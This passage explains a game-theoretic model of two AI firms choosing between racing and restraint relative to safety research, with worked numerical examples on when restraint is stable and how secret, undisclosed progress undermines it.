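Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety research. If both race instead of showing restraint by keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face a constant risk λ of losing everything. If λ is lower than that extra growth, joint restraint can't last, because either firm would do better to race. If λ is higher, both prefer joint restraint, but each may still race if it expects the other to. Constant racing stops being an equilibrium only when λ is above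 (1 − g)α. Above that level, a leader would rather slow down for a while to avoid the danger, even though its rival keeps racing and narrows the gap.

For example, let α be 2, β be 1 and g be one half. Restraint is then impossible if the risk is below 0.5, and constant racing is impossible if it is above 1. Between those values, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research, greater patience and a higher risk all favour restraint. Firms interested only in profit are therefore least likely to hold back when they think the danger is small.

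Even when firms restrain themselves, a follower races until it catches up. A policy that kept it permanently behind would therefore keep it racing, though its racing would do no harm in this model. The leader can lose little profit by holding back. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slowed until its rival caught up would expect only 1.5 percent less profit than if it raced throughout, even if the rival never stopped racing.

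Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a risk of 0.75, suppose one firm secretly starts to race while its rival keeps to the safe pace, and the rival will race forever once it finds out. If the rival finds out at once, the first firm earns 9 percent less than it would have by holding back. If the rival never finds out, the first firm earns 11 percent more. At this risk, restraint therefore lasts only if firms learn of each other's unreleased models quickly enough. If the risk is below 0.5, even immediate disclosure would not make them hold back. If it is 1 or more, restraint can last however long the firms hide their progress.
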